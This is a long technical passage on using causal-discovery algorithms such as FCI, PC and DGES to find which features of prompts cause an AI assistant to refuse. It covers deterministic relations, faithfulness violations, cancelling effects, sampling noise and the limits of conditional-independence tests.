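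The test fails because the 1,000 prompts about morphine form a single group, with no other group to compare it to. A chi-squared test checks whether the number of refusals in each group differs from the number expected if the groups were alike. With only one group, the observed and expected numbers are both 300, so the statistic is zero with zero degrees of freedom. If the software treats this as a lack of evidence for dependence, it deletes the edge.

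For continuous variables, the usual test relies on the partial correlation:

ρ(Y, Z | X) = (ρ_YZ − ρ_XY ρ_XZ) / √((1 − ρ_XY²)(1 − ρ_XZ²))

If Y is an exact linear function of X, then ρ_XY is 1 or −1, and the numerator and denominator are both zero. The software returns an error or a number produced only by rounding error. A nearly exact relation causes a milder problem. Suppose the table contains the number of words and the number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), with a correlation of 0.99. Holding one fixed leaves only 2 per cent of the other's variance, so detecting an effect of the same size takes about 50 times as many prompts.

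Totals can make FCI delete a true edge, just as categories can. Suppose refusal depends only on a prompt's total length, and the table also has the number of words in the steps and the number of remaining words. FCI correctly removes the edges between these two counts and refusal. If it then tests length and refusal given both counts, length can't vary because it is their sum, so FCI also removes the true edge between length and refusal.

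Labelling errors don't solve the problem. If a model labels O with 99 per cent accuracy and makes its mistakes at random, O varies slightly among prompts about the same drug. But this variation comes only from mistakes unrelated to refusal, so FCI still deletes the edge between O and R. In a large table, FCI now keeps the edge between N and R, because they remain dependent when the imperfect label is held fixed. The graph then links refusals to the drug's name but not to its class.

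### Separation when some variables are exact functions of others

Geiger, Verma and Pearl extended d-separation to graphs in which some variables are exact functions of their direct causes. Their rule is called D-separation, with a capital D. *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* (2026) proves that it is equivalent to adding to the conditioning set every variable whose value the set already fixes, then applying ordinary d-separation. *Causal Networks* (2013) describes a closely related rule, in which a set blocks a path if it does so under ordinary d-separation or if it determines a variable on the path.

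In the test of O and R given N, the conditioning set grows from {N} to {N, O} because N determines O. O is then fixed, so it can't carry information to R along any path. In the test of N and R given O, the set stays {O} because opioid status doesn't determine which drug it is, and O blocks the chain in the ordinary way.

One can also redraw the graph, as *A Graph-Based Inference Method for Conditional Independence* (2013) explains. If a deterministic variable is not in the conditioning set, arrows from its direct causes replace the arrows that leave it. To test whether O and R are independent given N, one therefore replaces O → R with N → R. This gives the fork O ← N → R, in which N separates O and R.

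The extended rule shows why PC should not have deleted the edge between O and R. N determines O by definition, so O and R would be independent given N whether or not the assistant reacted to opioids, and their independence is therefore not evidence about the edge.

Skipping every test in which the conditioning set fixes one of the two tested variables keeps the edge between O and R, but FCI can still get its direction wrong. Suppose people who ask about opioids mention doses more often, so that D ← O → R is part of the graph. D and R are independent given O, as the graph implies, and also given N, because N fixes O. If FCI tries N first, it stores N as the variable that separated D from R. It then examines the path D–O–R, finds that O is not in the stored set, and concludes that O is a collider. This puts an arrowhead at O on the edge between O and R. Since refusal comes last, the edge also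 gets an arrowhead at R and becomes O ↔ R. The graph now wrongly implies that asking about an opioid doesn't cause refusals.

In *On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2024) follow earlier work by Clark Glymour in holding that deterministic relations violate faithfulness in only two ways, both of which a repair has to address. The conditioning set determines either one of the tested variables or other variables that separate them.

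### Features that a template fixes

Researchers often generate prompts by filling slots in a template. The template fixes some features, such as whether the prompt mentions a dose, while others vary with the slot contents. If the table has a column for the template, FCI can test whether dose and refusal are independent given the template, and delete the edge between them because dose doesn't vary within a template. Without that column, the template's wording can be a latent common cause of dose and refusal.

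Günther and colleagues face a similar problem with river data. They pool time series from several catchments, and a catchment's altitude never changes, so its index determines its altitude. Their algorithm tests altitude against run-off without holding the index fixed. When it tests two variables that change over time, it holds the index fixed where that matters. The same approach to prompts would test dose against refusal across templates, and the drug in the slot against refusal within templates.

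Günther and colleagues prove that their method finds the right graph as the number of datasets grows. Here each template is a dataset, so a thousand prompts from each of twelve templates provide only twelve wordings from which to learn about the dose. The proof also assumes that no unrecorded property of a dataset influences both a recorded property and the outcome. Templates can easily violate this assumption, for example if the templates that include a dose also sound more clinical. The method allows only those latent common causes that are constant within a template.

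### Why a fixed reply leaves the tests intact

With greedy decoding and a consistent judge, the prompt's text determines the refusal label. But the table records features of the text, not the text itself, and texts with the same recorded features still differ.

Suppose that, among short prompts that mention a dose and no profession, one assistant always refuses the same fifth and never refuses the rest, while a second refuses each prompt with a probability of 20 per cent. If the staff draw prompts at random and record one reply to each, both assistants refuse 20 per cent of this group on average. If their average refusal rates also match in every other group, the tables of their replies have the same distribution, so every independence test has the same chance of each result. FCI doesn't need to distinguish the assistants, and it can't, because it uses only the results of these tests.

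For the greedy assistant, the variation within the group comes from unmeasured text, whereas for the second assistant it can come from random draws. The draws are independent of everything in the prompt, but the unmeasured text may be related to the rest of it. It may describe an emergency, for example, which is the kind of latent common cause that FCI allows for and PC doesn't. Sani and colleagues add independent noise to their simpler function of image features. Because the network adds no noise, this term represents the rest of the image, and treating it as independent is an assumption about photographs rather than about the network.

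The source of the variation also matters when the staff record more features. If the assistant samples its replies at random, R stays uncertain no matter how many features they record. With a greedy assistant, R varies only because of unmeasured text, and each added feature leaves less text unmeasured. Once the recorded features identify individual prompts, they determine R, and every other feature appears independent of refusal given those features. Long before that point, most combinations of features have too few prompts for a test.

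Repeating a prompt is useful only if the assistant samples its replies, because ten greedy replies to the same prompt contain no more information than one. Sampled replies help to estimate how likely the assistant is to refuse that prompt, but they provide little information about other prompts.

### How much of a refusal is chance

The staff can measure how much of the variation in R comes from sampling. Let r(X) again be the probability that the assistant refuses text X. The variance of R has three parts:

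Var(R) = E[r(X)(1 − r(X))] + E[Var(r(X) | features)] + Var(E[r(X) | features])

Sampling, unmeasured text and recorded features each contribute to the variance of the label. If r(X) is the probability that a reply to text X gets label 1 rather than 0, two replies to the same text get different labels with probability 2r(X)(1 − r(X)). Sending every prompt twice and halving the share of pairs that disagree therefore gives the contribution of sampling.

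Suppose half of the prompts mention a dose, and the assistant refuses 20 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest. The variance in refusal is 0.109, of which the dose accounts for 0.006, or 5 per cent. If, for 4 per cent of prompts, one of two replies to the same prompt is a refusal and the other is not, sampling accounts for 0.02, or 18 per cent. The remaining 77 per cent comes from other differences between the prompts. With greedy decoding and the same refusal rates, those differences would account for 95 per cent, and the dose would still account for 5 per cent.

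Real logs show that sampling can determine whether a model refuses. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) uses this randomness to estimate whether people stop using a chatbot after a refusal, by comparing prompts that a model refused with near-identical prompts that it answered. The study covers 354,127 conversations with 15 models, in 19 combinations of a model and a log. In one example, ten conversations with a version of GPT-4 Turbo opened with exactly the same request, and the model refused nine times and complied once. In another, a user sent the same yes-or-no question twice in one month and got one refusal and one answer.

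The models in both examples sampled their replies. The temperature setting controls how often a model picks less probable words. In WildChat, one of the two collections of logs, it was 1.0 for at least 99.6 per cent of the conversations with each model. In the other, LMSYS-Chat-1M, the default was 0.7, but users could change it and the logs do not record whether they did.

These examples show that refusal can vary for a fixed prompt, but not how often it does. Kireyev's matching pairs each refused prompt with an answered one, so it leaves out texts that the model always refused. Many pairs also differ in wording. One matches a request for something bad to say when cursing at neighbours with a request for something harmful to say when destroying someone's house, and this difference may explain why the model refused one and answered the other.

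Some apparent differences could also be labelling errors. Kireyev used one language model as the main judge and a second, WildGuard, as a check, and the two agreed on 89 per cent of first replies. However, only about a tenth of the replies in these logs were refusals, so a judge that never recorded a refusal would reach roughly the same figure. Agreement was especially poor for GPT-4o mini on ordinary traffic, where WildGuard classified as compliance 82 per cent of the replies that the main judge had labelled refusals. Kireyev suspects that this model often declines softly, by offering something else.

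For some models, a refusal is close to certain given the text. In Kireyev's study, Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68 per cent of prompts with at least a slight moderation risk, and for nearly half, a statistical model of the text put the chance of refusal above 90 per cent. Kireyev left this model out of the main results because it had answered too few comparable prompts. The study also excluded five other combinations because they had between 178 and 375 refusals, below the minimum of 500.

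A table of Llama-2's refusals would be hard for FCI too. Among prompts that the assistant nearly always refuses, R hardly varies, so FCI can miss a feature that matters only for those prompts. If an assistant refuses exactly the prompts that mention a dose, then R also determines D. An algorithm that tested whether D and P are independent given R would find no variation in D and delete the edge between them. FCI never runs that test when refusal is placed last.

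A refusal that is hard to predict from recorded features need not be random. Kireyev's statistical model used 1,024 numbers that represent the content of the prompt, plus a moderation score. It put the probability of refusal at only 50 to 56 per cent for the request that GPT-4 Turbo refused nine times out of ten. Ten replies are too few for a precise comparison, but the gap suggests that even a detailed numerical description misses something that affects whether GPT-4 Turbo refuses.

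Rows in such logs are also far from independent, because the same people return and often resend the same text. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on WildChat, accounting for repeat users made the standard error of Kireyev's estimate 6.55 times as large, so the 29,936 conversations gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones would. The loss of precision could be larger or smaller when testing whether a prompt feature and refusal are dependent.

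The newest model in these logs dates from April 2025, so current models may be more or less consistent. Even a temperature of zero (greedy decoding) doesn't guarantee identical replies. Computers round intermediate results, and the rounding can depend on which other requests the hardware processes at the same time. If two candidates for the next word are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and a different word early in a reply can turn a refusal into an answer. Sending a sample of prompts twice is therefore useful even at temperature zero.

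### Discovery methods that allow exact relations

Most of the published methods begin by detecting the exact relations. One option is the conditional entropy:

H(O | N) = −Σ p(n, o) log₂ p(o | n)

It is zero exactly when N fixes O. If 1 per cent of the labels for O are wrong at random, it is 0.08 bits, so the staff would need a threshold above zero. Li and colleagues instead predict each column from the others and check whether any error remains. The *DGES* page of the software package causal-learn describes a check based on the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which finds linear relations such as totals. With many columns and few rows, all these checks can find relations that exist only by chance.

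Some variants of PC include safeguards against exact relations. Tetrad's *PCD*, for example, is for tables with sums, ratios or duplicate columns. Other methods look for information equivalence, where two variables are each associated with a third but each is independent of it given the other. N and O are information equivalent with respect to refusal. An algorithm can keep the edge that describes the data more simply instead of deleting both. This favours O, because describing refusal takes only two rates with O, compared with four with N. But the variable that gives the simpler description may not be the one the assistant reacts to.

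Yang, Ghassami and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations*, review the earlier variants of PC and greedy search, as well as an approach that removes all deterministic variables. They note that most of this work doesn't establish which graphs the methods can recover, and that none of it considers latent common causes.

Li and colleagues instead assume that, among all graphs that satisfy the Markov condition, the true graph and those equivalent to it have the fewest edges. This assumption is weaker than faithfulness. It rules out PC's answer for the opioid example, because a graph without an edge to R violates the Markov condition. Their algorithm, DGES, first finds the smallest groups of variables connected by an exact relation. It then runs a modified Greedy Equivalence Search that ignores independences due to these relations.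 Finally, it searches exhaustively for a sparser graph among the deterministic variables and their neighbours.

In simulations, DGES and an exhaustive search generally recovered the links between deterministic and other variables better than the standard greedy search or a PC variant. On a table of 32 variables from drug trials, DGES detected that height, weight and body mass index are exactly related. DGES works with linear and nonlinear relations and with continuous or discrete data, but it assumes that no common cause is missing.

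It also doesn't solve the opioid example. The graphs N → O → R and O ← N → R imply different independences, but the exact relation between N and O makes both sets of independences true, so both graphs satisfy the Markov condition. Both also have two edges, so counting edges can't decide between them. The guarantee that Li and colleagues prove excludes this case, because it requires a variable to have fewer direct causes within an exactly related group than the group's size minus one. For a pair such as N and O, that allows no direct causes from the pair. For a total and its two parts, it allows one, so refusal may depend on the total or on one part, but not on two of the three.

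In one of their own examples, which falls outside the guarantee, they ran several algorithms on census data for 3,000 people. The data contained both annual income and an adjusted income, which is annual income times a constant. PC connected the two incomes to each other but to nothing else. DGES linked annual income to occupation, and adjusted income to age and sex. DGES improved on PC by keeping the links to income, but it divided them between the two incomes arbitrarily. Because each income is a fixed multiple of the other, no data could show that age is related to one of them rather than the other.

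Yang and colleagues say their method is the first with identifiability results for both deterministic relations and latent common causes. The method assumes that each variable is a linear combination of earlier variables and independent hidden sources, which variables may share. If the sources are not normally distributed, for example, a technique for separating mixed signals can recover how much each source contributes to each variable. Under further conditions, those contributions determine the causal graph. The linear model doesn't suit the hospital's table, where refusal and most features are yes-or-no variables and effects need not add up. Yang and colleagues also exclude the case of just two observed variables where one is a function of the other, because observations can't reveal which one is the cause.

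*Inferring deterministic causal relations* (Daniušis, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) presents a method for inferring the causal direction between two variables when each determines the other. The method assumes that the distribution of the cause is unrelated to the shape of the function that produces the effect. The effect's density then tends to be high where the inverse function, from effect to cause, is steep. Opioid status (O) doesn't determine the drug's name (N), so the method doesn't apply to them. It could run on two measures of a prompt's length that determine each other, but it would pick a direction even though neither measure causes the other.

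It is usually better to remove exact relations from a table of prompts before running FCI. The staff can drop one of the redundant columns, and FCI can still allow for latent common causes among the rest. If morphine and oxycodone have similar refusal rates, and so do the other drugs, little is lost by keeping only O. If the rates differ within a class, it is better to keep N or create a new column whose classes match the rates. When the table has a total and its parts, the staff can drop the total, as in the earlier example of steps and length.

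Alternatively, the staff can treat the drug's name and its class as one variable with several components. Ninad and colleagues point out that faithfulness can hold between such a variable and other variables even when it fails among the components. FCI would need an independence test that accepts groups of columns. An edge to refusal would describe the group as a whole, as with the markers of formality.

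## Whether effects on refusal cancel or stay hidden

A table without redundant columns can still violate faithfulness. A feature may affect refusal in two ways that offset each other, or two features may affect it only in combination. In both cases the independence test correctly shows that the feature and refusal are independent, but FCI wrongly removes the edge between them.

### Missing edges and wrong arrowheads

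*Adjacency-Faithfulness and Conservative Causal Inference* (Ramsey, Spirtes and Zhang, 2012) identifies two parts of faithfulness that algorithms like PC rely on. One of them, adjacency faithfulness, requires two variables with an arrow between them to be dependent no matter which other variables one holds fixed. FCI relies on this when deleting edges, so a violation makes it delete a true edge.

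Orientation faithfulness applies to three variables A–B–C in which A and C share no edge. If B is a collider, A and C must be dependent given every set that contains B. Otherwise, they must be dependent given every set that leaves B out. FCI uses this condition to find colliders. If only this condition fails, the edges are right but some arrowheads are wrong.

The following example shows how FCI can get an arrowhead wrong. Suppose U records whether a prompt gives the dose in milligrams, in tablets or not at all. Half of the prompts give a dose, whether or not the writer states a profession (P). Writers who state one mostly use milligrams, and the others mostly use tablets. The assistant refuses (R) 30 per cent of prompts with a dose in either unit and 5 per cent of the rest, so the true graph is P → U → R. The refusal rate is 17.5 per cent with or without a profession, so P and R are independent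 without conditioning on any other variable. FCI correctly deletes the edge between them and stores the empty set as their separating set. Because U is not in that set, FCI marks U as a collider. Refusal comes after the prompt and can't cause U, so the result is P ◦→ U ↔ R, which wrongly implies that giving a dose doesn't cause refusals.

This failure is detectable because P and R are also independent given U. If U were a collider, conditioning on it would have made them dependent. Zhang and Spirtes prove in *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference* that this kind of check can detect every violation of orientation faithfulness if the Markov condition and adjacency faithfulness hold. Ramsey and colleagues built the check into a variant of PC called Conservative PC. It examines all the sets of neighbours that separate A from C. If B is in some of them but not others, it marks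 the three variables as ambiguous and doesn't decide whether B is a collider. In simulations it ran almost as fast as PC and produced significantly fewer false arrowheads, even when the data were faithful to the true graph. The proof covers only PC, but the check makes as much sense for FCI, which finds colliders in the same way.

### Two effects that cancel

Now let T record whether a prompt contains technical detail. Stating a profession lowers the chance of a refusal by 20 percentage points if the detail stays the same. But 70 per cent of the writers who state a profession include technical detail, compared with 30 per cent of the others, and technical detail raises the chance of a refusal by 50 points. With a refusal rate of 25 per cent for prompts that have neither feature, the numbers are:

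| | Refused, no technical detail | Refused, technical detail | Share with detail | Refused overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No profession | 25% | 75% | 30% | 40% |
| Profession | 5% | 55% | 70% | 40% |

The direct effect is −20 points and the indirect effect is 0.4 × 50 = +20 points, so the total is zero. FCI finds P and R independent in its first round of tests and deletes the edge between them. It then treats T as a collider, because it needed no other variable to separate P from R, and outputs P ◦→ T ↔ R, as it would with a larger table. This graph omits the true edge between P and R and implies that technical detail (T) doesn't cause refusals, although technical detail has the largest effect in the table.

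Whether the missing edge misleads the staff depends on what they want to know. If they encouraged users to state a profession, and those users added technical detail as often as others who state one, the refusal rate would stay at 40 per cent. If they inserted a profession into finished prompts and changed nothing else, refusals would fall by 20 points. The graph also lacks an edge from technical detail to refusal, which is wrong for either purpose.

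Conservative PC doesn't help here, because only the empty set separates P from R. Zhang and Spirtes show that such a cancellation can't be detected when the table contains just these three variables. Their example is a contraceptive pill that raises the risk of thrombosis directly and lowers it by preventing pregnancy. If the two effects cancel, the data fit a graph in which the pill and thrombosis both cause pregnancy, and no independence test would rule that graph out.

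For prompts, the equivalent graph would have refusal causing technical detail, which is impossible because the prompt comes before the response. Staff who assumed that the table included every common cause could therefore notice that something was wrong. But FCI also allows for a latent common cause of technical detail and refusal, and this explanation hides the error.

Adding a column to the table can expose the cancellation. Weinberger (2017) notes in *Faithfulness, Coordination and Causal Coincidences* that recording an intermediate step on one of the routes produces a pattern that no graph fits. The staff could record such a step only on the route from profession to technical detail, because the steps between the text and the refusal happen inside the assistant and the table has no columns for them.

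### Two features that matter only together

Suppose the assistant treats a mismatch between a writer's stated profession and vocabulary as a sign of a pretext. It refuses only when a prompt does exactly one of two things: state a profession (P) or use clinical vocabulary (V). Each feature appears in half of the prompts, independently of the other.

Clinical vocabulary appears in half of the prompts that state a profession and in half of those that don't. The assistant refuses a prompt if it has exactly one of these two features. The refusal rate is then 50 per cent whether or not a prompt states a profession (P), and whether or not it contains clinical vocabulary (V), so refusal (R) is independent of each. P and V are also independent of each other, so FCI deletes all three edges in the first round and has none left to test. The resulting graph shows three unconnected variables, although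 P and V together predict every refusal.

The failure can also occur when the rule is probabilistic. In an example that Zhang and Spirtes adapt from Judea Pearl, a bell rings with probability 0.2 if two fair coins match and 0.8 if they don't, yet each coin is independent of the bell. Unlike the cancellation above, this failure is detectable, because P and R are dependent when V is held fixed, which is impossible in a graph without edges. FCI misses the failure only because it never tests for that dependence.

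The effects cancel only when the split is even. If 60 per cent of prompts used clinical vocabulary, the assistant would refuse 40 per cent of prompts with a profession and 60 per cent of those without, and FCI would keep the edge between P and R. It would still delete the edge between V and R, because that edge depends on the share of prompts that state a profession, which is still half. Real users are unlikely to produce an exact half, but researchers who construct prompts often aim for one. Choosing each prompt's features by tossing fair coins keeps the text from acting as a common cause, but it also creates the even split that hides this kind of interaction. Giving each feature a probability of 60 or 70 per cent avoids the problem.

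More generally, let stating a profession change the refusal rate by e₁ points in a share q of the prompts and by e₀ points in the rest. If the profession is unrelated to which group a prompt belongs to, the difference in the whole table is:

q·e₁ + (1 − q)·e₀

Stating a profession might lower refusals by 10 points when the question is about side effects and raise them by 30 points when it is about obtaining controlled drugs. If a quarter of the prompts are about obtaining drugs, the average effect is zero. Without a column for the topic, no test on the table can reveal either effect. *When Dependence Disappears* makes a similar argument about systems with a changing hidden state, such as an ecosystem where predators affect their prey's growth in opposite directions during collapse and recovery. It argues that dependence can disappear without precisely tuned parameters, but says that the usual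 result is a weak dependence, since an exact zero requires the shares of the states to balance.

### Weaker assumptions

Marx, Gretton and Mooij (2020), in *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions*, replace adjacency faithfulness with 2-adjacency faithfulness, which allows interactions like the one between profession and vocabulary. Under this assumption, two variables with an arrow between them can be independent on their own, as long as a dependence appears in combination with a third. For R, P and V, each pair must be dependent when the remaining variable is held fixed, and must stay dependent when any other columns are held fixed too.

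They prove that one variable in such a triple must be a collider, meaning that the other two have arrows into it. If the graph contains only these three variables, the data can't show which one is the collider. In some larger graphs, another variable makes it possible to tell, for example one that influences the collider and is unrelated to the other two. In the hospital example, the order of events implies that the arrows must run from P and V into R.

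Marx and colleagues use the assumption to find a variable's Markov blanket, the smallest set of variables that makes it independent of all the others. Their algorithm is a modified version of an older one called Grow and Shrink. For R, it starts with an empty list and adds any feature that is associated with R given the list, or that becomes associated with R when one more feature is held fixed. It adds P because P is associated with R given V, and then adds V because V is associated with R given P. It then removes any feature that is independent of R given the rest of the list, but P and V both stay. A Markov blanket normally contains a variable's direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. R has no effects in the table, so its blanket contains only its direct causes.

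With 20 features, the method's first pass can require 380 tests of one feature given another, in addition to 20 tests of single features. The method also misses dependences that appear only among four or more variables. Marx and colleagues leave a full algorithm for causal graphs to future work and assume no common cause is missing.

If that last assumption held for prompts, the staff could find direct causes of refusal with the Markov condition alone. Because refusal comes last, the condition makes R independent of any feature that isn't a direct cause when all the other features are held fixed. A feature that is still associated with R must therefore be a direct cause. The profession would be identified in both examples, because it changes the refusal rate by 20 points among prompts with the same technical detail and by 100 points among prompts with the same vocabulary.

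The argument fails if there are latent common causes. If an unrecorded emergency influenced both technical detail and refusal, profession and refusal would be associated when technical detail is held fixed, even if the assistant ignored professions. FCI's output explains the cancellation this way, and the tests can't rule it out.

Other weaker forms of faithfulness don't help with the cancellation either. *Weakening faithfulness* (Zhalama, Zhang and Mayer, 2016) keeps only the assumption that effects don't cancel among three variables that all share edges. Profession, technical detail and refusal all share edges and their effects cancel, so they violate this assumption. DGES assumes that the true graph has the fewest edges, so it favours the wrong graph, which has two edges, over the true one, which has three.

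*Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery* (Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler, 2026) allows for cancellation by using interventions to find the edges. It assumes only that intervening on a variable changes any effect the variable reaches by a single route. In the example, getting writers to state a profession changes the technical detail, and changing the technical detail changes refusals, so refusal is downstream of profession. Intervening to set the technical detail while also changing whether writers state a profession shows the 20-point direct effect. The proofs assume that no common cause is missing, and the evidence of better performance comes from simulated data, though such interventions are easy to run on a language model.

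### Whether exact cancellation would be a coincidence

The standard defence of faithfulness is that violations have measure zero, and cancellation is the easiest case to picture. In a linear model with a direct effect γ and an indirect effect αβ, the two cancel only if γ = −αβ. The possible values of α, β and γ fill a three-dimensional space, and those that satisfy the equation form a surface with no volume, so a point chosen at random has zero probability of landing on it. In the hospital's example, the total effect would be half a point instead of zero if 71 per cent of the writers with a profession included technical detail instead of 70. An effect that small can cause the same errors as exact cancellation in a finite table, but a larger sample makes them less likely.

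The argument depends on how the values arise. Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, compares it to the case of rational numbers, which have measure zero among the real numbers but which people encounter all the time because they don't pick numbers at random. Evolution similarly favours organisms whose internal mechanisms balance. For example, some sea slugs live in estuaries, where salinity changes with the tides. Two kinds of ion pump keep the sodium–potassium balance in their muscle cells steady over a range of conditions. Although water affects the cells in several ways, Andersen expects external and internal salinity to be statistically independent within that range, because slugs without this balance would have died.

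People can also balance effects deliberately. Weinberger discusses an example by the philosopher Daniel Steel, in which a city improves its roads, expects more speeding, and hires just enough police to keep traffic deaths constant. Steel argues that cancellation is assured only if some process pushes the effects towards the balancing values and nothing else moves them away.

Weinberger replies that deliberate or evolved balance always has a cause outside the variables whose effects cancel. In the city example, that cause is the decision about how many police to hire. In the evolution example, it is survival, since biologists only observe the organisms that lived. Adding the decision to the graph removes the violation of faithfulness, provided some possible decisions would have left the effects unbalanced. If biologists could include the organisms that died, the two salinities would be associated.

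This defends faithfulness as a principle, but it helps less with data from only one city. The decision has a single value in such data, and the independence remains.

In a later paper, *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, Weinberger (2023) accepts that violations are widespread in self-regulating systems such as thermostats, which work by feedback over time rather than by two fixed routes that cancel. He argues that the violations are harmless if the graph matches the time scale of the question. Once a thermostat has had time to react, a brief burst of extra heat makes no difference to the room's temperature, so a graph for that time scale should have no arrow from the burst to the temperature.

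### Whether safety training balances effects

Safety training adjusts a model's weights so that the model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. Developers measure the refusal rates and train further if the rates are too high or too low. This looks like the process that Steel's first condition requires, but whether it makes effects cancel depends on the target.

Training a model to refuse 5 per cent of harmless prompts overall doesn't constrain the difference in refusal rates between people who state a profession and people who don't. If the developer instead trains on pairs of prompts that differ only in the stated profession, and rewards equal treatment, training pushes the direct effect of profession on refusal towards zero, and a causal graph with no arrow from profession to refusal is then correct.

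Effects on refusal may cancel when a model is trained to refuse two groups at the same rate and the groups' prompts also differ in other ways. For example, if the groups are two professions and one writes more technical prompts, training can equalize the rates by removing the effects of profession and technical detail, or by leaving two effects that offset each other. The equal-rate target does not favor the first outcome over the second.

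Even then, the balance may not carry over to the hospital. The 20-point and 50-point effects are properties of the model, but the rise in technical detail from 30 to 70 per cent depends on who wrote the prompts. If it rises only from 40 to 60 per cent among the hospital's users, the total effect is −20 + 0.2 × 50 = −10 points, and the association returns. Steel's second condition excludes this kind of scatter. I therefore worry most about tables built from the developer's own test prompts or very similar ones.

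These arguments rely on analogy. Mazaheri and colleagues consider cancellation "very likely" in practice because control systems form, but their examples come from biochemistry, and Andersen's also come from biology. Neither work studies refusals or measures how often effects cancel across a sample of real systems.

One could test the analogy by comparing a model before and after safety training on the same prompts. If training made the effects cancel, the difference in refusal rates between prompts with and without a profession would shrink overall but stay large among prompts with the same technical detail. If training removed the model's reaction to professions, both differences would shrink. The earlier version also provides the kind of case Weinberger asks for in the reply, one in which the effects are not yet balanced.

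A provider that keeps adjusting a deployed model creates a feedback loop more like the thermostat's. If the provider corrects every gap in refusal rates between the two groups within a month, stating a profession has no lasting effect on those rates. It can still affect whether the assistant refuses a particular prompt today, which is usually what the staff want to know.

### Backup reasons for refusing

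Effects on refusal can also stay hidden without cancelling, because a model has more than one sufficient reason to refuse. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) studied model internals in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* and found redundant refusal features that act only when other features are suppressed. If the assistant has backups of this kind, it may still refuse after one reason is removed, because another takes over.

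The same can happen with features of the prompt. Suppose the assistant refuses 90 per cent of prompts that ask for a lethal amount, name an intended victim or do both, and 5 per cent of the rest. In a collection of harmful prompts, 96 per cent ask for a lethal amount, and the two features are independent. Naming a victim changes the refusal rate only for the other 4 per cent, so its average effect is 0.04 × 85 = 3.4 points. If every prompt asks for a lethal amount, the effect is zero and FCI deletes the edge between naming a victim and refusal.

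Changing one feature at a time can also miss such effects. If a prompt has both features, deleting either one leaves the chance of a refusal at 90 per cent, and only deleting both lowers it to 5 per cent. Even the assumption that Mazaheri and colleagues make fails when every prompt asks for a lethal amount, because removing the mention of a victim doesn't change the chance of a refusal, although naming a victim can directly cause one. The table needs enough prompts that name a victim without asking for a lethal amount, and enough that do neither. A collection of only clearly harmful requests will contain few prompts of either kind.

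## Conditional-independence tests and the number of prompts they need

When two effects cancel exactly, FCI deletes a true edge even though the test gives the right answer. FCI also deletes a true edge when the two columns are dependent but the test fails to detect the dependence. How often the test misses a dependence depends on the type of test, what it conditions on, and how much independent information the prompts contain.

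Each test starts from the hypothesis that two columns are independent given the conditioning set. The test rejects this hypothesis if the data would be too improbable under it, usually at the 5 per cent level, and FCI then keeps the edge for now. A test is valid at this level if it rejects a true independence at most 5 per cent of the time. Its power is the probability that it detects a real dependence of a given size.

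### Four kinds of test

The chi-squared test sorts the prompts into cells, one for each combination of values in the conditioning set. Within each cell, it compares the observed counts o with the counts e expected under independence, then sums (o − e)²/e over all counts in all cells. Testing whether length and refusal are independent given dose and profession requires four cells.

Partial correlation uses linear regression to predict each of the two columns from the conditioning set, then correlates the prediction errors. If all variables are jointly normal, the result is zero exactly when the two columns are conditionally independent. The test can give the wrong answer for yes-or-no features, which are not normal. Suppose half of the prompts mention a dose and half mention a child, independently. Of the prompts that mention both, 80 per cent are long and the assistant refuses 80 per cent.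 For all other prompts, both figures are 20 per cent. Length and refusal are independent within each of the four groups, so the chi-squared test is suitable here. But a linear regression can't represent an effect that requires both mentions, so its errors for length and refusal are correlated. The partial correlation is 0.12, which about 500 prompts are enough to detect with 80 per cent power, and FCI would then keep a false edge between length and refusal.

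Kernel tests use a function called a kernel to measure how similar two values are. They check whether pairs of prompts that are similar in one column tend to be similar in the other, after adjusting for the conditioning set. This lets them detect curved relations that partial correlation misses. For a yes-or-no feature, however, the kernel can show only whether two prompts have the same value.

The generalised covariance measure (GCM), which Shah and Peters (2019) propose in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, also works with prediction errors but allows any regression method. For each prompt i, it multiplies the two errors to get a product Rᵢ, and then computes:

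T = √n × mean(Rᵢ) / standard deviation(Rᵢ)

If the columns are conditionally independent and both regressions are accurate enough, T is approximately standard normal. Under some mild conditions, the regressions are accurate enough if the mean squared error of each shrinks faster than 1/√n. As a rough guide, with 5,000 prompts the predicted probabilities should typically be off by well under 12 percentage points.

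The GCM can miss effects that point in opposite directions. Suppose again that stating a profession lowers refusals for questions about side effects and raises them for questions about obtaining controlled drugs, so that the effects balance overall. If people state a profession equally often for both topics, the GCM averages the two effects to zero even when the conditioning set includes the topic. The chi-squared test can detect the effects because it squares the differences before combining them.

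The tests make different assumptions about the conditioning set, which may contain yes-or-no features or a text embedding. An embedding is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a model computes to represent a text's content.

| Test | Conditioning on yes-or-no features | Conditioning on a text embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | Each combination of values has several prompts. | Unusable, because almost every prompt has its own cell. |
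| Partial correlation | The features' effects add up. | Effects are linear in the embedding's numbers. |
| Kernel tests | Each combination has several prompts, or similar combinations behave alike. | Prompts with similar embeddings behave alike. |
| GCM | The regressions predict both columns well. | The regressions predict both columns well from the embedding. |

### Why no test works for every continuous variable

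Shah and Peters prove that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose the joint distribution of the vectors X, Y and Z has a density. For any sample size and any level α between 0 and 1, if a test rejects with probability at most α for every such distribution in which X and Y are independent given Z, then it also rejects with probability at most α for every such distribution in which they are dependent given Z. A test that is valid for all these distributions therefore can't detect any dependence better than chance. The result still holds if the variables are bounded or if X and Y are discrete, but Z has to be continuous.

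Suppose that whether a prompt mentions a dose (X) and whether the model refuses are dependent given a continuous number Z. The proof changes the digits of Z from, say, the tenth decimal place onwards so that they encode X. The table looks almost the same as before, so a test that rejected independence for the old table will also reject it for the new one. But X can now be read from Z, so it adds no further information about refusal, and the test has rejected a conditional independence that holds.

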